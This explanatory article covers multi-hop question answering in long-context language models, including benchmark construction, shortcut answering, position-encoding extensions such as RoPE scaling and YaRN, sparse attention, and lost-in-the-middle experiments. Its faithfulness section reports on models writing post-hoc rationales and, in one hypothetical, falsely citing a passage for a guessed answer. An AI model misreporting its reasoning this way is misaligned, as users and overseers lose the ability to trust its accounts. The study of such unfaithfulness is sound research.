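# Multi-hop question answering and reasoning faithfulness in long-context language models

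## Multi-hop questions, context windows and what faithful reasoning means

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering a question that needs two or more separate facts, called hops, usually from different places in a text. Researchers use such questions to test whether a language model can combine information, since a model can answer many simpler questions by finding one matching sentence. The task matters more in practice now that models accept longer inputs. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) note in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* that the input limit has grown from about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to millions. A person can now give a model an entire case file and ask about facts that are hundreds of pages apart. The model may not find and combine those facts, and even a correct answer may not have come from the file.

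An invented example shows the parts of the problem.

- Question: In which town did the architect of the Velmouth Library grow up?
- Passage A: The Velmouth Library opened in 1931. Its architect, Edith Marlow, also designed the post office.
- Passage B: Edith Marlow grew up in Harnwick, where her father cut stone.

The answer is Harnwick. Passages A and B are the gold evidence, and Marlow is the bridge entity, the name that links them. A realistic input also contains distractors, such as a passage saying that Thomas Reddy, architect of the Velmouth swimming baths, grew up in Pelldon.

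A model can overlook Passage B among dozens of others and reply that the text does not give the town, which Zhang and colleagues call a recognition failure. It can also find both passages but fail to connect them, naming Marlow as the architect and then answering "Pelldon" because an architect from Velmouth grew up there. This is a synthesis failure. A third kind of failure is harder to see because the answer is right, so an accuracy score counts it as a success. The model may reply "Harnwick" because its training data included a biography of Marlow, or, if Reddy's passage is absent, because Harnwick is the only childhood town in the input.

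### Tokens, context windows and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model accepts at once, including the question, the passages and whatever the model writes in reply. A million-token window holds roughly 750,000 words, while the two Velmouth passages take up about forty tokens.

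Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. Every token produces three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of token *i* with the key of each token *j* at or before position *i*, which gives a score:

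s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, m)), with the sum over all m ≤ i

Token *i* receives the sum of its own value vector and those of the earlier tokens, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own learned way of producing queries, keys and values.

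Because attention weights sum to one, every added distractor competes with the gold evidence for a share of a fixed total. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the input length. The formula for these scores has no term for token order, so models add position information separately, most often with rotary position embedding (RoPE). Most methods for lengthening a context window adjust how this position information is encoded.

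Order also matters for the join. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the tokens of Passage B can draw on Passage A only if Passage A comes first. Otherwise, a later token has to make the connection. If the question comes at the end of the input, the model cannot use it while processing the passages. Written reasoning eases some of this because each token the model produces becomes part of the input. Once the model has written "the architect is Edith Marlow", the bridge name is right next to where the model needs it. The position of the evidence also affects accuracy in practice, most famously in the pattern known as "lost in the middle".

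### Three question sets and their construction

Much of the evidence on multi-hop reasoning comes from three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Researchers usually report results on them as exact match or F1. Exact match gives credit only when the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words found in the reference and the share of the reference's words found in the answer. Both scores range from 0 to 100 when averaged over a test set.

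Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA*, the oldest of the three, by collecting about 113,000 questions from paid crowd workers. They first mapped the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles. If article *a* links to article *b*, the subject of *b* can usually serve as a bridge, so workers saw both opening paragraphs and wrote a question that needed the two together. In about a quarter of the tasks, workers instead wrote a question comparing two similar entities, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams. Workers also marked the sentences that supported each answer. In the standard format, a model receives the two gold paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors that a word-matching search retrieved from Wikipedia.

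The marked sentences allow a joint score, which gives full credit only if the model answers correctly and picks the right supporting sentences. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) considered this test too weak because choosing sentences is a series of yes-or-no decisions and need not involve reasoning. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions, each with a chain of explicit facts. The facts come from Wikidata, a database that stores statements as triples of subject, property and object. The chain for the Velmouth question would be (Velmouth Library, architect, Edith Marlow) and (Edith Marlow, childhood town, Harnwick).

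Ho and colleagues generated the questions from templates. For bridge questions, a program checked that the first article mentioned the bridge but not the answer and that the second mentioned the answer. Some questions use one of 28 logical rules, such as that the father of a person's father is that person's grandfather. Automating the process introduced some errors. In a hand check of 100 training questions, eight had a triple that did not match the Wikipedia text.

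*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) built multi-hop questions by joining existing single-hop questions wherever the answer to one appeared in the wording of another. For example, "Who designed the Velmouth Library?" could be joined to "Where did Edith Marlow grow up?" if Edith Marlow designed the library. Crowd workers then turned each chain into one natural question. The dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs of context. A second version pairs every question with a near-identical context that lacks one needed fact, so the correct response is to decline to answer.

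### Shortcuts, recall and guessing

A model can sometimes answer a question that links two facts without combining them. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, where they tested HotpotQA with a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine information from two. It scored 67 F1, while the best model on the public leaderboard at the time scored just under 70. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. The reader is meant to use the reserve to identify the bonobo, then find its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the reader can find the answer without knowing anything about the reserve. Graduate students who saw only one of the two gold paragraphs still scored 82 F1, compared with 87 for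 those who saw both.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged 27 to need more than one hop. Another 35 had distractors too weak to rule out a shortcut, as with the bonobo, and 34 were answerable in one hop whatever the distractors. The remaining four had faulty annotations. Yang and colleagues had judged about 6 percent of their own sample to be single-hop. The two samples differ in composition, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Min and colleagues seem to have applied a stricter standard of what a question requires. Better distractors helped less than one might expect. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs to fool the single-paragraph model, its score fell to 47 F1, but retraining on such paragraphs brought it back up to 60.

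Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue around this problem and stated it as a comparison of probabilities. If a model performs each step correctly with probability *p*, it completes all *k* steps with probability at most *p*ᵏ, assuming the steps are independent. Suppose it can also guess the last step correctly, without the earlier ones, with probability *r*. If *r* exceeds *p*ᵏ, the shortcut is more likely to succeed than the reasoning. With *p* = 0.9 and four hops, *p*ᵏ is about 0.66, so longer questions favor shortcuts unless *r* is very low.

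To push *r* down, the team trained models to answer questions with needed information withheld, then discarded the questions they got right. In the Velmouth case, one filter would blank out the name and ask "Where did [blank] grow up?" with Passage B and nine distractors in view. If a model still answered Harnwick, the team would discard the pair. Only 26.5 percent of second-step questions passed this filter. Another filter removed first-step questions that a model could answer without any passage. The distractors came from the gold paragraphs of other questions, which makes them hard to tell apart from the real evidence. When pairs were not filtered, the F1 of a one-paragraph model rose from 32 to 59, so that step accounts for much of the difference from the older datasets.

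| Question set | Paragraphs per question | F1 from one paragraph | F1 from the question alone | GPT-4o-mini, exact match without passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 10 | 64.8 | 19.6 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 10 | 60.1 | 27.0 | 23.1 |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 32.0 | 4.6 | 13.1 |

The F1 columns come from Trivedi and colleagues, who used models from 2021. The last column comes from *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026), which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini without any supporting text as a control for its own search system. This column measures parametric knowledge, which the model acquired in training, together with some guessing. Guessing matters on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where 31 percent of all answers are yes or no and random guessing would get about half of those right. *LastingBench* (2025) reports the same ordering for most of the models it tested, with exact-match rates as high as 41 percent on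 HotpotQA when the context was removed.

As models learn more, they can answer more MuSiQue questions without the passages. The dataset's filters tested only what models could do without the text in 2021. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5 reached 25.0 exact match without passages, nearly double the score of GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-5 rewrote sub-questions for the search system, it often filled in bridge entities that the search had never returned. Models stronger than GPT-5 can presumably answer an even larger share of the questions without the text.

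Fictional news is one way around this. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 15 timelines of ten news events each, with made-up people and organisations, and write articles about them. They checked the names against Wikipedia. To keep the stories from retracing real events under new names, they also had the model propose several incompatible continuations after each event and picked one at random. Each question has seven options, one of which is that the evidence does not allow an answer. Because the team knows which article contains which fact, it can withhold exactly one fact.

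Models often guessed when a needed fact was removed. On multi-hop questions with all the evidence present, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right answer 88 percent of the time in a sample. With a needed fact missing, it correctly declined to answer only 25 percent of the time. The open models in the study had the most trouble when the bridge was missing, which corresponds to deleting Passage A and keeping Passage B. In most of their errors in that case, they gave the original answer.

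A model can still guess answers from the wording when the facts are invented. Glockner and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo multi-hop questions with four options and no articles. It got 53.6 percent right, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. They found no obvious clues and suspect that a model from the same family as the one that wrote the questions can detect which option such a model would write. A correct answer on NeoQA is therefore good evidence that the model did not recall it, but weaker evidence that the model used the articles.

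### Context faithfulness and process faithfulness

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before their answer. These steps alone do not prove that the answer came from the text. That would require two different properties, and researchers have often used the word "faithful" for both.

Context faithfulness describes how the written steps relate to the supplied text. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) defines it for individual steps in a reasoning trace. Given a question and a set of reference passages, a step is context-faithful if every claim it introduces is either directly supported by the passages or follows from them by valid deduction, which includes combining facts from two passages. A step fails if it contradicts the passages, contains made-up information or brings in outside knowledge, even if that knowledge is true. A trace is context-faithful when all its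 steps are.

Process faithfulness concerns the relation between the written steps and the computation that produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) frames it as whether a trace reflects the model's internal reasoning process. One violation is post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps only rationalise an answer the model had already reached. Anyone with the passages can check context faithfulness, but there is no comparable reference for checking process faithfulness. Developers can inspect the numbers inside a model, but nobody can reliably read a full line of reasoning from them.

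The Velmouth question shows how the two can differ. Suppose a model has memorized the answer, Harnwick, from its training data and selects it immediately. It then writes that Passage A names Marlow as the architect and that Passage B places her childhood in Harnwick. The passages support every step, so the trace is context-faithful, yet they did not affect the answer. An experimenter could show this by changing "Harnwick" to "Dunsey" in Passage B, because the model would still answer Harnwick.

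With Passage B removed, the model writes that Passage A names Marlow and that it recalls from elsewhere that she grew up in Harnwick. If that is how it reached the answer, the trace is process-faithful but not context-faithful, because nothing in the input supports the second step. The answer is correct in both cases.

An answer can be correct even if the model didn't base it on the passages or report its reasoning accurately. With both passages in its context, a model might guess Harnwick from the sound of the name, then falsely claim that Passage A gives the architect's home town. A model could also base its answer on the passages and report its reasoning accurately but still be wrong, for example if Passage B named the wrong town because of a printing error.

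Shen and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 1,183 traces from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two expert annotators labelled each trace. They judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers unfaithful (23 percent) and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful (48 percent). These figures need some caution as measures of process faithfulness, because the annotators saw only the written text and inferred the underlying process from signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A model that rationalises fluently would pass. The questions also came from logic, mathematics, biology and general-knowledge tests and included no long documents. Pham and colleagues, who did supply passages, likewise found unsupported steps behind many correct answers.

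## How models are adapted to longer context windows

Developers usually train a language model on short texts first and lengthen its context window near the end of training, because long sequences take a lot of compute to process and long documents are scarce. Researchers call the lengthening stages long-context continued pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then on 50 billion in sequences of 32,768 and 240 billion in sequences of 262,144. The two lengthening stages made up less than 2 percent of the training tokens up to that point.

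Unmodified models tend to fail on longer sequences because their position encoding works only at the lengths used in training. Developers therefore adjust the position encoding before they continue training. Many also change the attention mechanism to reduce computation.

### Position as rotation

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. It divides a vector of length *d* into *d*/2 pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position *m*, the arrow of pair *j* turns by *m* · θ(j), where

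θ(j) = b^(−2j/d) radians, for j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

The base *b* is a constant, 10,000 in many early models. Pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns a little more slowly than the one before. When the model compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, the attention score becomes

s(m, n) = (1/√d) Σ a(j) cos((m − n) θ(j) + φ(j)), with the sum over all pairs j

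The values a(j) and φ(j) depend on the content of the two tokens. Position affects the score only through the distance *m* − *n*, so the same two vectors 100 tokens apart get the same score at the start of a text as at the end.

The angles of fast pairs differ clearly between neighboring tokens but soon repeat, since pair 0 returns to almost the same angle after about six tokens. The angles of slow pairs barely change between neighbors but can be used to distinguish long distances. In *MrRoPE*, Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare this to writing a number in digits, with the fast pairs as the units digit and the slow pairs as the leading digits.

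Take a model with *d* = 128, a base of 10,000 and a training window of 4,096 tokens, the values of Meta's Llama 2. It has 64 pairs. Within a window of *L* tokens, pair *j* makes

r(j) = L · θ(j) / 2π turns

Over the training window of 4,096 tokens, pair 0 makes about 652 turns and pair 45 makes just over one. The remaining 18 pairs, 46 to 63, never complete a turn. The slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn, so in training it covers only the first 27 degrees of the circle. On an input of 131,072 tokens, 32 times the training window, it would make 2.4 turns, and nearly all of those angles would be new to the model. Tian and colleagues attribute the failure of RoPE models on longer inputs mainly to these incomplete turns.

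### Slowing the rotations

The simplest method is position interpolation, which scales the new positions down to fit the old range. If the window grows from *L* to *L′*, the extension factor is *s* = *L′*/*L*, and the model treats position *m* as *m*/*s*. In a 32-fold extension, the token at position 131,072 gets the angles that belonged to position 4,096, so every pair's angles stay within the range seen in training.

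This reduces local detail, because every pair now turns 32 times more slowly, including the fast pairs that did not need slowing. Pair 0 moves by 1.8 degrees per token instead of 57, so neighboring positions look almost alike and the model has more trouble telling the order of nearby words. Some further training helps, but Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that earlier projects using interpolation managed only about an eightfold extension before the output deteriorated.

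NTK-aware scaling spreads the change unevenly. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which suggests that they struggle with fine detail when their inputs lack fast-varying components. The method keeps every position as it is and raises the base instead:

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

This formula follows from requiring that the fastest pair keep its speed and the slowest slow down by a factor of exactly *s*. Pair *j* then slows by a factor of s^(2j/(d−2)). For a 32-fold extension of the example model, the new base is about 338,000.

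However, only the slowest pair gets the full slowdown, so the other 17 incomplete pairs still reach unfamiliar angles. Pair 46, for instance, made 0.87 turns in training but makes about 2.2 at the new length. Peng and colleagues found that NTK-aware scaling beats interpolation before fine-tuning but does worse after it. Users also had to set *s* higher than the extension they wanted.

Many developers therefore raise the base well beyond this value and then continue training, an approach called adjusted base frequency. In the example, a base of 1 million keeps 15 of the 18 incomplete pairs within their trained angles at 131,072 tokens, and the other three exceed theirs by at most 17 percent. But the middle pairs lose more of their resolution, and the model has to relearn how to use them, which can take a lot of computing. Tian and colleagues cite 57,740 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single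 graphics processor) to extend the largest Llama 2 model to 32,000 tokens in this way.

There is no settled rule for choosing the base. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) keeps it at 10,000 for sequences of 4,096 tokens and raises it to 1 million for both 32K and 128K tokens, which the report found gave better retrieval than interpolation alone. *SpectralShift* (2026) uses 1 million for 32K but 10 million for 64K, ten times the value A.X K2 uses for 128K. Others start from the NTK-aware formula, which *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) uses to raise the base from 1 million to 4 million when the window grows from 32K to 128K.

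### YaRN and its attention temperature

Peng and colleagues designed YaRN to treat each pair according to how many turns it makes in the original window. Pairs that make many turns keep their speed, because the model needs them for local order and has already met all their angles. Pairs that never complete a turn get the full interpolation. The pairs in between get a blend:

θ′(j) = (1 − γ) · θ(j)/s + γ · θ(j)

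Here γ is 0 if r(j) is below 1, 1 if r(j) is above 32, and (r(j) − 1)/31 in between. Peng and colleagues found these cutoffs by experiment on the Llama family and advise tuning them for other models. In the example, 21 pairs stay unchanged, 25 are partly interpolated and 18 are fully interpolated.

The table shows how many times more slowly selected pairs of the example model turn after a 32-fold extension.

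| Pair | Turns in the original 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | Base raised to 1 million | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 37 | 32 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 33 | 5.6 | 32 | 6.1 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 32 | 15.7 | 36.5 | 32 |
| 63 | 0.08 | 32 | 32 | 93 | 32 |

YaRN also changes the attention scores themselves. Softmax gives every token some weight, so attention spreads out as the input grows, as *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) explains. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points above all the others. Among 4,096 tokens it gets 3.5 percent of the attention, but among 131,072 tokens it gets only 0.1 percent. YaRN counters this by dividing all scores by a temperature *t* below 1, which widens the gaps between them. The recommended value follows from

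√(1/t) = 0.1 · ln(s) + 1

For a 32-fold extension, √(1/t) is about 1.35 and *t* is about 0.55. Both the query and the key are multiplied by 1.35, so the score is multiplied by about 1.81. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) gives the derivation. In the example, the relevant token's share would rise from 0.1 percent to about 6 percent. Real scores are less regular, and distractors that score nearly as high as the gold evidence have their scores multiplied by the same factor.

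The temperature rule is fitted to experimental results rather than derived from theory. Peng and colleagues tried different temperatures on four LLaMA models and fitted a formula to the ones that gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. The same values worked fairly well for Llama 2.

A test of the whole method extended the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in two steps, using books cut into segments of about 64,000 tokens. After 400 training steps at *s* = 16, the model worked up to 64K but broke down at 128K, where its perplexity exceeded 10. Another 200 steps at *s* = 32, still on 64K segments, brought perplexity at 128K down to 2.37. The extension took 384 GPU-hours in total. The result is impressive for so little training, but perplexity is weak evidence of multi-hop ability, because a model can predict most words from the sentences just before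 them without joining facts from distant passages.

Peng and colleagues also tested the extended models on short texts. They extended an older LLaMA model 16-fold with each method, trained it for 400 steps and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. The original model scored 35.7. It scored 25.9 after position interpolation, barely above chance, and 27.7 after NTK-aware scaling. It scored 30.0 with YaRN but 32.7 with the same blend of rotations and no temperature, so the temperature may reduce accuracy somewhat on short inputs. The loss was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which fell from 43.8 to 41.7 after the 32-fold extension.

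Dynamic scaling sets the extension factor *s* to the current input length divided by the original window, with a minimum of 1, so inputs that fit in the original window keep the original rotations. Whenever *s* changes, every stored key needs a new rotation, so the software has to store keys before rotating them.

### Searching for the right speeds, or removing them

Tian and colleagues argue that YaRN's straight-line blend disturbs the faster pairs in its middle band more than necessary. They propose a blend that starts more gently and steepens towards the slow pairs. Without further training, a model using their blend recalled more than 85 percent of the facts in a 128K needle test, in which the model must find facts hidden in long filler text.

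Instead of using a fixed formula, LongRoPE gives each pair its own factor, so that θ′(j) = θ(j)/s(j), and searches for the factors that work best on validation tasks. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM*, say it can reach very long windows with little harm to short texts but requires a one-time search. The factors depend on the model and the validation tasks, so a developer cannot simply calculate them for a new model.

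According to Qiao and colleagues, the more any of these methods steadies the angles at long range, the more local resolution it loses. They also found that the methods interact badly with quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. An eightfold extension with YaRN or NTK-aware scaling worked on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at normal precision. On quantized versions, NTK-aware scaling and plain interpolation failed entirely at long lengths, and YaRN degraded sharply.

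Another option is to remove RoPE altogether. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares two ways of extending the model on 100 billion tokens, applying YaRN and removing RoPE. It reports that both worked well, but the version without RoPE was clearly better at the longest lengths tested. A model without RoPE still has some information about order, because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

### A staged recipe: Apertus 1.5

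*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes in unusual detail the complete recipe used to extend the context windows of two models from the Swiss AI Initiative. The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and handle text, images and audio. Both had trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens before the team lengthened the window in four steps, to 32,768, 65,536, 131,072 and 262,144 tokens, with 50 to 63 billion training tokens per step. Each step continued from the previous one at a low, constant learning rate, which limits how much the model changes. Whenever the sequence length doubled, the team halved the number of sequences per batch.

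Along the way, the base of the position encoding rose from 500,000 to 4 million, and an additional scaling factor rose from 8 to 32. The Instella-MoE team also combined methods, using a base of 8 million with YaRN to extend the context window from 4K to 64K tokens. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model used long inputs much less well with a base of 10,000 and no YaRN.

Most of the Apertus training tokens in every step came from the same high-quality mixture that the team had used just before the extension. This helps a model keep its existing skills. The remainder, about 22 billion tokens per step for the smaller model, consisted of long documents and synthetic tasks. In the last step this remainder broke down as follows:

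| Type of data | Tokens | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| English documents | 5.69 billion | 26.0% |
| Documents in other languages | 3.81 billion | 17.4% |
| Images with text | 6.29 billion | 28.7% |
| Audio with text | 1.22 billion | 5.6% |
| Synthetic tasks | 4.86 billion | 22.2% |

In the first of three synthetic tasks, the model counts how often certain words occur in a document. In the second, it restores the original order of a document's shuffled sections. In the third, it retrieves a fact hidden among similar-looking entries. All three require the model to use distant text, and a program can check the answers. But none requires it to follow a bridge entity from one passage to another, as the Velmouth question does. The model also gets less direct instruction than the table suggests, because it trains only on the short answers, not the surrounding documents. The team estimates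 that these answers made up about 0.05 percent of the synthetic-task tokens in the last step.

The smaller model then lost most of its long-context ability during supervised fine-tuning, the phase in which a model learns to act as an assistant from example conversations. The team ran this phase with sequences of 16,384 tokens. Afterwards, the model's score at 262,144 tokens on RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and counting tasks, had dropped from 54.8 to 8.3. Its scores on short inputs had not changed, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop.

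The team responded with a second round of fine-tuning at the full 262,144 tokens. For the smaller model, this round used 35 billion tokens, about two thirds of which were still short examples. Most of the long material was images and audio. Long text made up only 1 percent of the tokens and consisted mainly of the same three synthetic tasks. Reinforcement learning and preference training followed, and both improved long-context scores even though neither used long documents.

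A software fault also affected some measurements. When the team converted models for evaluation, the conversion program dropped the position-scaling settings without warning. The converted models did worse than the originals, and the missing settings caused part of the apparent loss of ability.

Other developers have used very different numbers of tokens to extend the context window. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 billion for Yi-Lightning, 120 billion for DeepSeek-V3 and 800 billion for the largest Llama 3 model. DeepSeek-V3 divided its tokens equally between 32K and 128K. The AliceAI team found that a longer 32K stage did little to improve long-context scores and devoted most of its training to the 256K stage. In Qwen3's long-context stage, three quarters of the tokens were in sequences of 16K to 32K and the rest were in shorter ones. These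 choices are hard to compare because the models differ in many other ways, so controlled training experiments give better evidence of how they affect multi-hop accuracy.

### Why long inputs are expensive

In standard attention, each head in each layer computes a score for every pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token, which makes n(n + 1)/2 scores for an input of *n* tokens. Increasing the input length 32-fold, from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens, raises the number of scores about 1,000-fold, from about 8.4 million to 8.6 billion. Most other parts of the model process each token separately, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length. As inputs become very long, attention therefore goes from a minority of the model's computation to most of it.

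Longer contexts also require more memory. While writing an answer, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In a common design, each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers. This takes about 4 kilobytes per token in each layer. With 61 layers, a million tokens would fill about 250 gigabytes, which is more than a typical processor can hold.

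Sliding-window attention reduces the number of attention scores by letting each token attend only to its recent past. With a window of 1,024 tokens and an input of 262,144, it needs roughly 128 times fewer scores than full attention. The drawback for multi-hop questions is that if Passage B comes 50,000 tokens after Passage A, no token in B can attend directly to A in such a layer.

For this reason, developers usually combine local layers with some that attend to the whole input. Gemma 4, an open-weight model family from Google DeepMind, alternates local layers, which use sliding windows of 512 or 1,024 tokens, with global layers, and the last layer is always global. The local layers process nearby text with less computation, while the global layers can connect distant passages.

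A linear attention layer folds each token into a running state of fixed size instead of storing a key and value for every token. Compute then grows only in proportion to the text's length, and memory use stays constant. But a fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of an ever longer text, so most developers again keep some layers of full attention. The AliceAI model has 36 linear layers and 12 full ones. On very long inputs, this cuts attention compute to roughly a quarter of what full attention in every layer would need, but that compute still grows quadratically because of the full layers.

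Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, compared the two kinds of hybrid under controlled conditions. They trained models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens in 4K-token sequences, then on 5 billion tokens in 32K-token sequences. Hybrids with sliding windows handled inputs beyond 4K better before the 32K training, but hybrids with linear attention did better after it. Both types handled long inputs better when their full-attention layers had no RoPE. The models were small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold in large ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a design that handles longer inputs well without training on them is not necessarily the best one to train further.

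### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V4

Sparse attention lets each token attend to a small selection of earlier text from anywhere in the input. The Chinese developer DeepSeek combines sparse attention with compression in its V4 models, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes in full. Most of the layers in these models alternate between two types.

In the lighter type, the model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small component called an indexer scores all earlier entries against the current token and selects the highest-scoring ones. The larger model, V4-Pro, keeps 1,024. A million tokens of input produce about 250,000 entries, so each token attends to about 0.4 percent of them. In the heavier type, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both types also give each token uncompressed access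 to the 128 most recent tokens.

DeepSeek reports that, at a million tokens, V4 uses 73 percent less computation per generated token and a 90 percent smaller KV cache than its previous model, V3.2. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the savings over full attention are larger. V4 needs about 2 percent as much cache memory as the common design described above.

The selection step adds a way to fail on multi-hop questions. If the question mentions only the Velmouth Library, the indexer can find Passage A from that name but may miss Passage B, which mentions only Edith Marlow. The model gets further chances because it makes a separate selection at every layer and for every new token. Once it has written Marlow's name in its chain of thought, the indexer can use that name to find Passage B. The heavily compressed layers also give the model access to a rough version of the whole text. Whether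 this is enough in practice needs to be tested.

DeepSeek phased in the new attention during training, as it raised the sequence length from 4K tokens to 16K, 64K and finally 1 million. The smaller model, V4-Flash, used dense attention for the first trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention at 64K, after a short stage to train the indexer. The A.X K2 team switched later, after its model had reached 128K. DeepSeek kept a similar combination in its next release. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the first two layers use sliding windows and the other 38 use a new version of compressed sparse attention.

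### Context windows in late 2026

Developers now offer models with context windows of hundreds of thousands to several million tokens. The smaller Gemma 4 models accept 128K tokens and the larger ones 256K, while both DeepSeek-V4 models accept 1 million. SubQ Savant, which the company Subquadratic released on December 2, 2026, has the longest window of these models, at 4 million tokens, or about 3 million English words.

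Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) attributes this length to a form of sparse attention in which the computation for both selection and attention grows only in proportion to the input. DeepSeek's indexer, by contrast, still compares each token with all earlier entries. Subquadratic calculates that, when reading 4 million tokens, an attention layer needs 575 times less computation than dense attention. DeepSeek and others have already moved away from dense attention, so Subquadratic's timings are more informative than this comparison. Savant takes 10.3 seconds to begin answering after 1 million tokens and 45 seconds after 4 million. This is 4.4 times as long for four times the input, close to the proportional growth that the company describes.

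A model's specified window is the amount of text it accepts, which can exceed the length of the sequences it was trained on. Subquadratic trained Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens. *TuringLLM* (2026) reports results at 256K and 512K tokens for a model trained only up to 128K, which reaches the longer lengths by stretching its position encoding.

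## Experiments that move the evidence within the context

If a model used its whole context equally well, its accuracy would not depend on where the gold evidence is. Researchers test this by moving the evidence while keeping the question, distractors and input length the same. The first well-known experiments used questions that need only one fact. Later ones moved two or more facts together or apart, which is closer to what a multi-hop question requires.

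### The U-shaped curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with its answer in a single Wikipedia paragraph. They placed that paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 distractors and varied its position from first to last. The distractors were the passages that a search system ranked most relevant to the question, excluding any that contained the answer. With 19 distractors, the input was about 3,000 tokens long. A reply counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

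The table shows accuracy with 20 documents for each position of the gold document. It also shows accuracy with no documents and with the gold document alone.

| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
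| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the gold document moved from first place to tenth, leaving it lower than with no documents at all. This drop is part of the U-shaped curve that made "Lost in the Middle" famous, but the other models show the curve less clearly. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B varied by less than 5 points across positions, and LongChat-13B mainly did better when the document was at the start. Adding distractor documents lowered accuracy for Claude and MPT far more than a bad position did.

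Liu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The curve remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, and when they shuffled the distractors and told the model they had done so. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with four times the context window gave almost identical results, so a larger window did not by itself help the model use the text. In the Llama 2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model favored only the end of the context, while the larger models favored both ends. Theoretical work reviewed in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) traces both biases to the network's design.

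The effect is much smaller in recent models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test with different questions. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the seven others, which included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. With only 500 questions, gaps that small could be largely due to chance. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. All these models answered without extended thinking, and Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias. The strongest models of 2026 also find single facts almost perfectly in much longer inputs.

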